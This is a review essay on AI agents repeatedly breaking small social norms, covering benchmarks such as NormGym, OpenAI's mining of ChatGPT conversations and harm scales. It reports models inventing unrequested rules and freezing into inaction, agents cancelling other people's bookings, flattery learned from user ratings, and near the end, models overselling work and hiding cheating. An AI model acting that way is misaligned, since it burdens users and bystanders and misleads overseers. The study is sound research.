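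In the test, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where the forbidden door is the nearest exit. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each turn and 20 for each violation. Leaving by the forbidden door would cancel the reward for both goals, whereas walking ten squares further to another door would deduct one point, so an agent that knew the norm would have a strong incentive to follow it.

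Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals but passed only 55.3% of the episodes in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0%, rising to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Both models did almost as well in the new settings, passing 51.3% and 40.7% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 24.0% in the café, and none of the four smaller models passed more than 3.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, which might do better.

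The human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks for most of the norms, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that people are better than the models.

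### Learning from one's own violations

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each stated belief against the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 turns but hardly improved after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and getting crosses. This is the closest the study comes to chronic violations, because the agents kept getting evidence but made little use of it.

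A model's beliefs improved most after its own violation, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after correct behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief from turn 40 to turn 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves without a cross. It changed its mind only when one of its own moves brought a penalty.

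Part of this difference may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. When a model broke the norm, its next prompt included a written notice, and the violation stayed in its written memory. When another agent broke the norm, the model got only a small red cross in that turn's picture. The written record included the other agents' recent positions but not their penalties. A model that missed the crosses, or forgot them a few turns later, would appear to learn only from its own violations.

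A violation is also usually more informative than a correct move, even to an ideal learner. If an agent gets a cross for using the bottom door, something about that move must be forbidden, whereas using the left door without a cross rules out only the norms that forbid that move. But this difference can't explain why a model would ignore 173 moves that each contradicted its belief. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

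If workplace agents learn in the same way, each one would have to break a new team's norms before it could learn them, even if the team had followed them in front of it all week. It would also need a reaction as clear as the red cross, and colleagues rarely react that clearly.

The models also invented rules. When the researchers split Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, the model correctly learned that the queue bent to the left, but also concluded that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. Following these extra rules doesn't count as a violation, so a model can pass while avoiding things nobody minds. In an office, such an agent might be needlessly stiff, and its colleagues wouldn't correct the extra rules because they wouldn't know it was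 following them.

Harsh penalties could also lead to inaction. The researchers trained simpler programs from scratch, with a million turns of practice for each norm. One type achieved every goal in the café when violations and collisions were not penalised, but only about 11% of goals when they were. With penalties, it waited on more than half of its turns, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited. Its joint success barely improved, from 6.7% without penalties to 8.0% with them. A company that heavily penalised every small breach in training could similarly end up with an agent that avoids offence by doing very little.

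### Training a model to learn norms

The researchers next tried to train normative competence in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model. In one exercise, it read the history of an episode and picked the norm from a list. In others, it chose a permitted move or judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. A final exercise combined choosing moves with judging them. The researchers trained the model on 33 norms and then tested it on 17 new ones from the same families.

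The combined training worked best, but it raised joint success on the new norms only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Training on choosing norms from a list raised it to 3.9%, training on choosing moves raised it to 2.0%, and training on judging moves alone did not improve it.

The model had learned the exercises themselves much better. For example, its accuracy at judging moves under unfamiliar norms rose from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9%. It could often judge a single move when given the relevant history, but it seldom discovered a norm during an episode and then acted on it. Its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others. Larger models might benefit more from the same training, but the study did not test this.

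### A debate that excludes outsiders

Wynn and colleagues studied norms of writing instead of movement. In their experiment, from October 2026, a newcomer and two established members answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Each writes an answer with reasoning, then revises it over three rounds of discussion. The members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed their norm. Otherwise they reply with a refusal such as "No response" and give no hint of what was wrong.

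The 48 norms include adding a smiley, opening with "Great question!" and replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the members' reasoning, so learning the norm could benefit it. It mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the 50 questions.

In the simplest version, the newcomer's only help was a written record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. More capable models, including a version of Claude Sonnet, also largely failed with the same approach.

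They then added a normative module, a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four kinds:

- Direct Edit changes the message to match the patterns in earlier discussions, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down what the rule seems to be, then edits the message to follow it.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe and enforce, and uses them to revise its idea of the rule.
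- Contrastive compares the members' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused an answer.

Direct Edit was the most reliable, with messages following the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the editing model. It reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a model that writes down the wrong rule then edits every message to follow it.

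Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs some explicit means of reasoning about norms, but part of the improvement may have come simply from telling the model that a norm existed. The newcomer's instructions told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage, but did not mention a norm. The instructions for Infer + Edit and Contrastive stated that the members had a hidden norm or criterion. In an earlier test with group chats, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved greatly after a hint that there might be a hidden norm. A fairer comparison would have given the newcomer the same hint without a module.

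Some norms were much harder than others. Modules succeeded about 61% of the time when they only had to insert a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17% when a word had to appear an exact number of times. A model may have learned that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount, so these scores don't measure learning alone. Results also differed widely between nearly identical norms. When the norm was to open with a made-up word, Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax".

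### Copying irrelevant habits

Members of a group also have personal habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members such habits, for example using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish", to test whether the modules could distinguish them from the norm. The modules mostly could not, and those that followed the norm better tended to copy more of the habits. In one case, a module identified the norm of including a lightning bolt, but also treated a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required in every message.

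Copying everything is a reasonable policy for a newcomer if it has no drawback, because the norm will be among the things it copies. Wynn and colleagues therefore introduced a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules were told about the limit but still copied the habits, which left little room for the answer or the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The researchers contrast this with experiments in which young children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

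Direct Edit copied irrelevant habits partly because its instructions told it to match the communication patterns in the transcripts. Neither it nor Infer + Edit received examples of failed messages. Theory of Mind and Contrastive copied somewhat less but still included irrelevant habits. Their failure is more informative because Wynn and colleagues designed them to take sanctions into account.

*NormGym* includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The table compares the two tests.

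| | *NormGym* | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano |
| Irrelevant habits | All the others pause after each move or use the same door | Individual members use particular symbols, words or formats |
| Sanction | A red cross at the moment of the forbidden move | A refusal in response to a whole message |
| What the researchers measured | Whether the model still achieved its goals without a violation | Whether the newcomer's messages included any of the habits |
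| Result | Still perfect for six of eight norms | Frequent copying |

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model in the café could have paused after every move, as the others did, and still had a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than those in the debate, and it had already mastered all eight norms without the distraction. The sanctions in the café were also clearer, since a cross identifies one move, whereas a refused message might contain twenty possible mistakes. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

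Even GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble with the two norms that forbid a particular door. When the bottom door was forbidden, it interpreted the other agents' pauses as queuing or giving way, and did not learn the rule. A workplace agent could similarly mistake one person's way of signing off for a team norm, or miss a real norm because something else was more noticeable.

### Bayesian rule induction

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that needs no sanctions to learn norms. It assumes that everyone else is following the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up something it would normally want, the learner takes this as evidence of a norm. The simulated car that copied nearby drivers followed three of them off the motorway, but a learner like this could also consider that they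 might have had a different destination.

The learner has a list of possible norms and a probability for each. After each action it sees, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new probability of the norm = probability of the action if the norm holds × old probability of the norm ÷ overall probability of the action

In the simulation, agents gather apples in an orchard where parts of the land belong to different agents, and one norm forbids taking apples from someone else's land. Suppose the learner initially gives this norm a 5% probability, then sees a hungry agent walk past a neighbour's apple to a tree further away. Suppose also that an agent would do this 90% of the time if the norm held and 20% if it didn't. The overall probability of the action is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.235, so the new probability of the norm is 0.045 ÷ 0.235, or about 19%.

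A second observation of the same kind raises the probability of the norm to 52%, a third to 83% and a fourth to 96%. If an agent then takes a neighbour's apple, which would happen 10% of the time under the norm and 80% of the time without it, the probability drops to 73%, so the norm is still the most likely explanation. In the actual system, the learner works out how likely each action is, with and without the norm, by calculating how well the action would serve the other agent.

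Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner 68 possible norms, five of which the three other agents followed. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five, whereas methods based on trial and error can need millions of steps. It did badly with one duty, which required farmers to pay the agent that cleaned the river. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and they often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty, and after 300 steps it gave the duty only a 40% probability of existing.

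By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the extra rules were near-duplicates of real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw agents move around when it was that dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

In another experiment, three learners began with no norms and watched only each other. They tried out possible rules, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and eventually settled on the same set of rules, many of them silly. Nobody punished violations, so these were closer to shared habits than to norms. Several AI agents in one workplace could conceivably convince each other in the same way of a rule that none of the people there wanted, and that rule could be harmful.

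The method's advantage is that it counts all the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief about distance through 173 contrary moves. If each move were 10% likely under the supposed rule and 80% likely without it, a Bayesian learner that began 95% sure of the rule would be less than 4% sure after three of them.

The method's main weakness is that a person has to write the list of possible norms, which would be impractical for an office. The learner also has to see everything the others do and know what they want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities. The model might also propose the candidate norms, with the calculation used to track the evidence for each. Neither of the 2026 studies tried this combination.

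Even with perfect calculation, an agent would learn little from the invented team channel. The learner in the orchard learns most when somebody gives up something they want, but a thumbs-up is less work than a written reply, so busy colleagues would probably use one whether or not they objected to longer answers. Convenience and a norm against longer answers predict nearly the same behaviour, so hundreds of thumbs-ups would barely change the probability that the norm exists.

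## Measuring small failures that recur

Researchers can easily count how often an agent breaks a norm they invented, as in *NormGym*. A company with millions of users doesn't know which of their expectations its system is violating, so it can't count violations this way. OpenAI tried to identify those expectations by starting from users' reactions.

### Working backwards from a worsening mood

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data. The search works as follows:

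1. A model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes its evidence.
3. Once models have examined many conversations, they group the diagnoses by theme.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. As a check, the models compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only conversations, and found differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone.

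The search can find failures that nobody has listed, because it starts with an effect on a person and works back to its cause. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended nearly every message, eight turns in a row, by asking the same question about whether to go on instead of taking the obvious next step. The user told it to stop. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would probably have passed them all, since each question was harmless by itself.

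In a later OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) started instead with a list of 19 kinds of failure. They had recent models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 old public conversations, and a judge model checked the replies for these failures. This gives a rate for each failure, even one that occurs only a few times in 100,000 conversations. For three recent models, the rates differed from those in real use by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, partly because old chats contain little agentic work.

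Repeated offers are not among the 19 categories, and a judge that grades only the last reply could hardly detect them. One category, "calculator hacking", covers a model that uses web search as a calculator. OpenAI could count this habit only after discovering it. The two methods therefore work best together, because the search for worsening moods can supply new categories for the list.

### What users' moods leave out

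A signal that doubles the chance of finding a violation is useful for searching but is a poor measure of how common violations are. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. These percentages are invented, since Sheahan gives only the ratio. Out of 100,000 conversations, a search of the 10,000 where the user's mood worsened would find at most 200 violations. It would miss the 900 in the other 90,000, which is 82% of the total.

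The search also depends on people showing their annoyance. Users who talk to an assistant alone do this quite often. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations. But a user who gives up after one bad answer writes no later messages, and people in a group can mute the agent instead of complaining.

Bystanders are even harder to include. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation only because the user became anxious. The girl was not part of it, and the user might have been delighted if the advice had worked. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Those people were presumably upset, but the search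 would miss this because they were not talking to the agent.

Some users get angry when an assistant behaves correctly. A person who wants help talking someone into sending a gift card may resent a warning and welcome a polished draft. Reani and Tian (2026) therefore argue in *LCAM*, an untested conceptual framework, that satisfying a user's immediate preference is not the same as alignment. Sheahan's method allows for this because the model can classify ChatGPT's behavior as acceptable. When a complaint involves a local norm, though, the model would need information about that norm to tell whether the complaint is justified.

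The signal would become dangerous if a company trained its models to keep users in a good mood. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, traces GPT-4o's flattery to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery much worse. An agent trained this way could learn to soothe a colleague it had just interrupted, which would remove the evidence of the interruption without preventing the next one.

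Sheahan says that OpenAI uses sentiment only to find conversations worth examining, and does not treat it as a goal. This is a sensible precaution, but if the company fixes whatever the search finds, failures that upset users will still get more attention than those that upset only bystanders.

### Severity and repetition

Reviewers often rate how severe a failure was. Sheahan had models do this on a scale from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and more capable models gave ratings closer to those of human experts. Such ratings help a company decide what to investigate first, but they don't measure how often the failure happens.

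Suppose an agent has 50 interactions a day and each has a 2% chance of breaching a norm, independently of the others. The chance of a day without any breach is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so:

chance of at least one breach in a day = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If an agent has 50 opportunities a day to breach a norm and a 2% chance of doing so each time, the expected number of breaches is one a day, or 250 over 250 working days. If each takes colleagues ten minutes to sort out, they lose nearly 42 hours a year. A single failure that took 42 hours to repair would probably lead to an investigation, whereas the small breaches would appear as 250 trivial incidents, if colleagues reported them at all. Adding up hours this way makes sense only for harms of the same kind, since it would be odd to claim that enough long messages equal an injury.

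Learning changes the total number of breaches far more than you would expect from the first day. The table gives the expected total for four agents that all start with a 2% chance of a breach per interaction.

| What the agent learns | First day | First five days | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 5.0 | 250 |
| The norm, after the first breach each day, but it forgets overnight | 0.64 | 3.2 | 159 |
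| The norm, permanently, with a one-in-four chance after each breach | 0.89 | 2.9 | 4 |
| The norm, permanently, after the first breach | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1 |

All four agents have the same 64% chance of at least one breach on the first day, so a one-day test that recorded only whether a breach occurred could not distinguish them. Over a year, one commits 250 times as many breaches as another. An agent that never learned but breached the norm at half the initial rate would still commit 125, many more than the agent that has to make the same mistake about four times before it learns. For a single norm, then, permanent learning would prevent more breaches than halving the error rate, even if the learning were unreliable. Agents that lose their corrections overnight gain little from learning during the day.

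### A ten-point harm scale

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) rates the harm in 20 test scenarios from 1 (benign and aligned) to 10 (catastrophic). The scale is based on what an action does to the world, who it harms, whether it can be undone and whether its effects are limited. Level 2 is for behaviour that is misaligned but "trivial and fully reversible".

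A long reply in the invented team channel would fit level 2 well. But if a reviewer rates each reply separately, a year of such replies has an average score of 2 and a worst score of 2, the same as a single reply.

The reviewer could instead rate the year's replies as a single event. Recurring harm appears only at level 6 of the scale, which is one step above irreversible harm to the organisation and also covers leaking confidential plans for layoffs. The same replies could score 2 or 6, depending on what the reviewer counts as one event, and neither score seems right.

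Adding up the scores is also meaningless, because the levels rank harms but the steps between them have no fixed size. A level 2 breach on each of 250 working days would total 500, while an agent that copied itself to a computer outside its operator's control would score 9.

Repetition can also make a reversible harm harder to undo. Anyone can delete an unwanted message, but deleting 250 of them does not restore the time people spent reading them, and colleagues who muted the channel may never unmute it.

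Das and colleagues had little need for fine distinctions at the bottom of the scale, because each of their scenarios describes a single act, such as deleting the only off-site backup, and they rated none below 4. The lack of such distinctions would be a problem if a company used a similar scale to monitor an agent's everyday work.

### The Genie Coefficient

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes a measure that comes closer to everyday failures. The Genie Coefficient, a play on the Gini coefficient of economic inequality, would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. The request is interpreted as a reasonable person would have understood it, so measuring the gap requires human judgement.

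They distinguish two kinds of failure, which can occur together. An agent may do the wrong thing by taking a request too literally, such as buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. Or it may do what was asked but harm others in the process. For example, an agent asked to buy a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, don't count as either kind.

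Much of their advice on building a test would also suit minor norm violations. They recommend testing the model together with the software that gives it tools and freedom to act, and varying that freedom to find out which limits work. They also recommend making the same request in several contexts that call for different responses, and counting whether the agent did its job, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions.

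The proposal has no formula or data yet. In reply, EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have tried to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan mention existing tests of related behaviour but argue that nothing yet connects them. Zhao and colleagues had already built scenes in which an agent can reach a goal acceptably or unacceptably, which is close to one of the designs Schneier and Raghavan suggest.

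The proposal does not mention repetition after a correction, which is the more important gap for chronic violations. Schneier and Raghavan want to weight each failure by its harm and to score agents on their worst behaviour. An agent that irritated its colleagues every day but never did anything drastic could score very well. Harm weights could capture this if testers also counted how often each failure happened over a long period, but the result would then depend heavily on the weight they gave to a trivial breach.

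The reasonable-person standard also fits local norms poorly. A reasonable stranger might well thank a designer in writing, because only a team member would know that people there use an emoji instead. The relevant comparison is with a reasonable newcomer who has been in the channel for a week.

### What a good measure needs

A breach rate should be measured per opportunity to break the norm, not per action. Suppose only one message in 50 gives an agent an opportunity to break a norm, and the agent breaks it every time. Its breach rate is 2% per message, which suggests an occasional slip, but 100% per opportunity. The video study of halting self-driving cars could not provide a rate per opportunity because it did not count the junctions that the cars handled well.

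An agent in a small group has few opportunities to breach a norm, so estimates of its breach rate will be uncertain. If an agent has 40 opportunities in a week and commits no breach, its true rate could still be 7%, because an agent with that rate would have no breaches in about one week in twenty. Testers could combine results from many teams, but they would have to keep each team's norms separate. Otherwise an agent that always offends one team in 50 would look the same as one that occasionally offends all of them.

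The measure also has to cover the agent's behaviour after it is corrected. Suppose one agent commits 12 breaches in 40 opportunities every week. Another commits 24 in its first week, then learns from the complaints and commits two a week. The first agent would do better in a one-week test, but by the end of the third week it would have committed 36 breaches and the second 28. Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often models went on breaking a norm within a short chat, and the same calculation would work over days or weeks.

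Companies could also look for repetition in the disputes that agents cause. LaPosta (2026), in *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI*, proposes treating repeated complaints, reversals and rework as an early warning that nobody can explain or take responsibility for an automated process. One proposed measure of success is that the same conflict around the same process recurs less often. The proposal is a short abstract without results, and the method would miss annoyances that people tolerate without complaining.

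A count of breaches doesn't measure the work they create for other people. A reply that takes a moment to delete counts the same as an emoji that leaves a request unanswered for a day. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers noted how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. If reviewing and repairing an agent's contribution takes longer than writing it themselves, the maintainers have lost time even when they accept it. *NormGym* records how many steps the other agents take to reach their goals, so a newcomer that blocks the queue can affect the result even if it finishes its own task.

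People break norms too, so an agent's rate of violations means little without a human baseline, such as the human-made changes that METR included. For a workplace agent, the natural comparison is a new colleague in the same channel with the same information. A new colleague might write too much for two days and then stop. If so, writing too much would be unremarkable in an agent's first two days but would matter much more in its third week.

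The people judging the agent should come from the place where it works. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives some idea of what an outside judge can miss. The researchers had models revise faulty answers, once with a user's feedback and once without. They selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. When the researchers had planted the errors themselves, Gemini chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for revisions by a strong model and 81% for revisions by a weaker one. With feedback from real conversations, the figures fell to 34% and 54%.

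The results from real conversations are less certain, because human reviewers often disagreed with the model that decided whether a revision had fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded feedback that applied only to one user, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Local norms are usually this specific, so an outside judge would probably do even worse with them.

Rating posts also takes time. If eight colleagues had to rate forty posts a day, the rating would bother them more than the posts do. They could instead rate a small random sample, with at least two people rating each post to distinguish one person's taste from a group norm.

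Testers also need groups with opposing norms, like those that Jacniacki and Bilski created, to see an agent's default manner. Reani and Tian distinguish "underfit", when a system gives too little for the situation, from "overreach", when it does too much. A single annoyance score would not show which had happened.

### The yardsticks compared

The studies of people, machines and models used very different yardsticks, partly because most of them were not trying to measure chronic violations.

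| Case | What the researchers recorded | Breaches after a correction | Human baseline | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel's experiments | Reactions to a deliberate breach | Students often continued on purpose | People committed the breaches | Mostly the student who broke the norm |
| Suchman's photocopier | How misunderstandings arose | Described, not counted | None | The researcher |
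| Self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen) | Details of encounters in 18 hours of video | Not followed | None | The researchers |
| Coding agents (METR) | Share of changes that maintainers would accept | None, as each model had one attempt | 47 human changes | Project maintainers |
| The café and Every's office | Incidents that people remembered or reported | Some anecdotes | None | Staff, companies and reporters |
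| Household tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Goal achieved, norm followed, and both together | None, as no scene included a correction | None | A program |
| Requests for objects (Abrams and colleagues) | Share of cases in which a model chose the expected object | None | Answers from 210 people, used to select the scenes | An answer key |
| Group chats (Jacniacki and Bilski) | Repairs after sanctions, and later breaches | Within one short chat | None | A language model |
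| Simulated café (*NormGym*) | Share of episodes with both goals achieved and no violation | Not in the main score, which covers a test after learning has ended | Best of about four attempts per norm | A program |
| ChatGPT conversations (Sheahan) | Rule violations where the user's mood worsened | Within one conversation | None | A language model |

METR had the best judges, and Jacniacki and Bilski came closest to measuring repetition. But no study in the table followed one agent for weeks while the people around it judged its behavior.

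Such a study looks feasible. The workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied produced roughly five responses per team each working day for five months. Members of each team could have rated a sample of these responses in the first week and again in later months, and noted when somebody had corrected the agent. But they would have to agree to let researchers read their messages, and people who know they will be rating an agent may correct it more often.

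## Is this a separate alignment problem?

Better measurement could show how often AI agents break small norms, but not whether these failures are a separate problem. That depends on whether they differ from catastrophic misalignment in what causes them, how people notice them and what prevents them. The table compares the main cases on these points and lists who is harmed in each. It omits Garfinkel's students because they broke norms on purpose.

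| Case | Cause | Signs of trouble | Who bore the cost | What helps, or probably would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | The users' talk and most of their actions never reached the machine | Obvious to anyone listening | The users | Questions to the users, or more sensors |
| Self-driving cars | Software that missed what people nearby were doing | Hesitation, honking, people jumping back | Mostly other road users | Better reading of gestures and gaps |
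| Coding agents | Project conventions that the agents missed or ignored | Maintainers' comments, when they gave any | Maintainers | Instruction files backed by automatic checks |
| The café in Stockholm | Knowledge that Mona probably had but did not use, and messages it lost track of | Complaints from staff, some of them to reporters | Baristas and suppliers | Delayed messages and a better memory |
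| Group chats | A default manner from training | Emoji, jokes, silence, criticism | Simulated members | Open criticism, or a hint that a norm exists |
| Catastrophic misalignment | A goal that the developers would reject | Perhaps none until a severe event | Possibly everyone | Better training and oversight, and limits on what the system can do |

Missing local knowledge explains only some of these cases, since Mona and the models in the group chats probably had much of the evidence they needed. Still, all of the small failures can be explained without a hostile goal. Mona would have no reason to resist a setting that held its messages until morning, whereas a system with a hostile goal might well resist a change that interfered with that goal.

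Such a system would also have a reason to hide its behavior. The agent in the hypothetical team channel breaks norms in public, forty times a day, and any member could point to an example. But no single post is bad enough to make anyone investigate, and nobody keeps track of the total.

### A general rulebook and a particular group

Developers already give their models written principles, so they could try to solve the problem by writing better ones. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that this would work. In their example, a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The word "helpful" fits all three, so the model has to interpret the principle each time and may do so inconsistently.

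Local norms make this harder because the principle does not mention the group. In one of their examples, an AI moderator enforces a rule against slurs and bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed as a term for themselves. The rule suits most online groups, and the moderator applies it correctly.

Edelman and colleagues expect the damage to spread beyond the people directly affected. They write that as agents take over roles people used to fill, "norm-blind agents" could weaken the informal understandings and mutual expectations that hold social order together. This is plausible, since colleagues who can no longer rely on an emoji to mean "I'm dealing with it" have lost a shared understanding. But the researchers don't measure this effect, and a team might agree on a new signal. They propose representing values and norms in a more structured way, for instance by treating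 group behaviour that individual desires cannot explain as evidence of a norm, as the Bayesian learner in the orchard did. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

A general rulebook may be more useful than this argument suggests, because even though it can't list every team's norms, it can include instructions for finding them. When Winiarek and colleagues told models to find earlier messages like the latest one and copy the group's response, the models followed hidden norms almost perfectly. The instruction was the same for every group, and only the messages differed. So agents need local information to follow local norms, but they don't necessarily need a different kind of training for each group.

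*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) questions whether "alignment" is the right word for problems of this kind. Researchers usually think of alignment as a relation between one person's intent and one agent's behaviour. Extended to a whole society, this view implies that people share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand each other. Leibo and colleagues think societies work despite real and lasting disagreement because they have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. This sense varies with context, is often arbitrary and changes over time, and people reinforce it through approval and disapproval.

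The team channel fits this description well. Its eight members may disagree about whether a written record of every update would be useful, and the thumbs-up lets them work together without settling the question. An agent that served the wishes of whoever wrote its instructions could disrupt this arrangement even if it understood those wishes perfectly. No document written in advance could fully specify what is appropriate among friends and family, because, as Leibo and colleagues also point out, that depends on their particular history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner.

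Their theory supports the claim that these failures are distinct, but it implies that calling them an alignment problem may mislead. If the goal is to fit in with a group whose members want different things, there is no single intent to align with.

### Mistakes and misalignment

One could also argue, more simply, that the agents made mistakes, and that "alignment" is therefore the wrong word. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI systems. It sorts risks into four areas according to what would prevent them. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from interactions among many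 people, organisations and AI systems, so correcting any one of them would not be enough.

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe to detect it in a language model's internal activity, even if the model cannot put it into words.

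An AI system can make a mistake for an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in the outside world. For example, a system might tell a normally funny joke about death to someone at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral. Similarly, hospital staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so a system that reads only the digital records may make bad decisions.

Several small norm violations are mistakes in this sense because the system, like the joker at the funeral, had no access to the relevant fact. The copier could not detect that its users had three pages, and the agent in the team channel could not find out that two people had muted it.

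By Shah and colleagues' definition, however, a violation would count as misalignment if the evidence was available to the model. In the privacy experiment, probes could identify what was suitable to share from the models' internal activity, yet one model often disclosed private information. Those disclosures would count as misalignment. Many of Gemini 3 Pro's failures in the household tasks probably would too, because a broad hint was enough to double its compliance. A default preference for long written replies comes from training, and Shah and colleagues list a comparable habit, a model's tendency to agree with its user, among their examples of misalignment.

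An agent can have evidence about a norm and still fail to understand it. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief about the café's norm despite plenty of evidence against it. This looks like a mistake caused by limited ability, since nothing suggests that the model had worked out the true norm and disregarded it.

A correction can also change the classification. Suppose the user at the funeral tells the system where they are, and ten minutes later it makes another joke about death. The second joke is harder to excuse as a mistake because the system now has the information. If the system had lost the user's message by then, the joke would again count as a mistake, though the user would hardly notice the difference. Whether a repeated breach counts as misalignment may therefore depend on how the operator set up the agent's memory.

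Shah and colleagues add that a mistake involves a fairly short sequence of outputs. A single post in the team channel is short enough to meet this condition, but a year of posts is not. The year of posts is not a structural risk either, because one change to one agent would end it. The accumulated harm therefore fits neither area. This is consistent with their framework, because they do not claim that its four areas cover everything.

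They leave mistakes out of their research plan because they think ordinary safety engineering can prevent most severe ones. Developers can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, release it in stages, or add a "shield" that checks whether each action is safe before the system carries it out. This is reasonable for a paper about severe harm. But a shield wouldn't stop the forty daily posts in the team channel, because it would correctly classify each one as safe. The posts may be mistakes, but the usual remedies for mistakes don't prevent them.

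### Overselling and training incentives

Small faults and catastrophic ones could still have the same origin, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). Drawing mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they sometimes cheated without clearly saying so.

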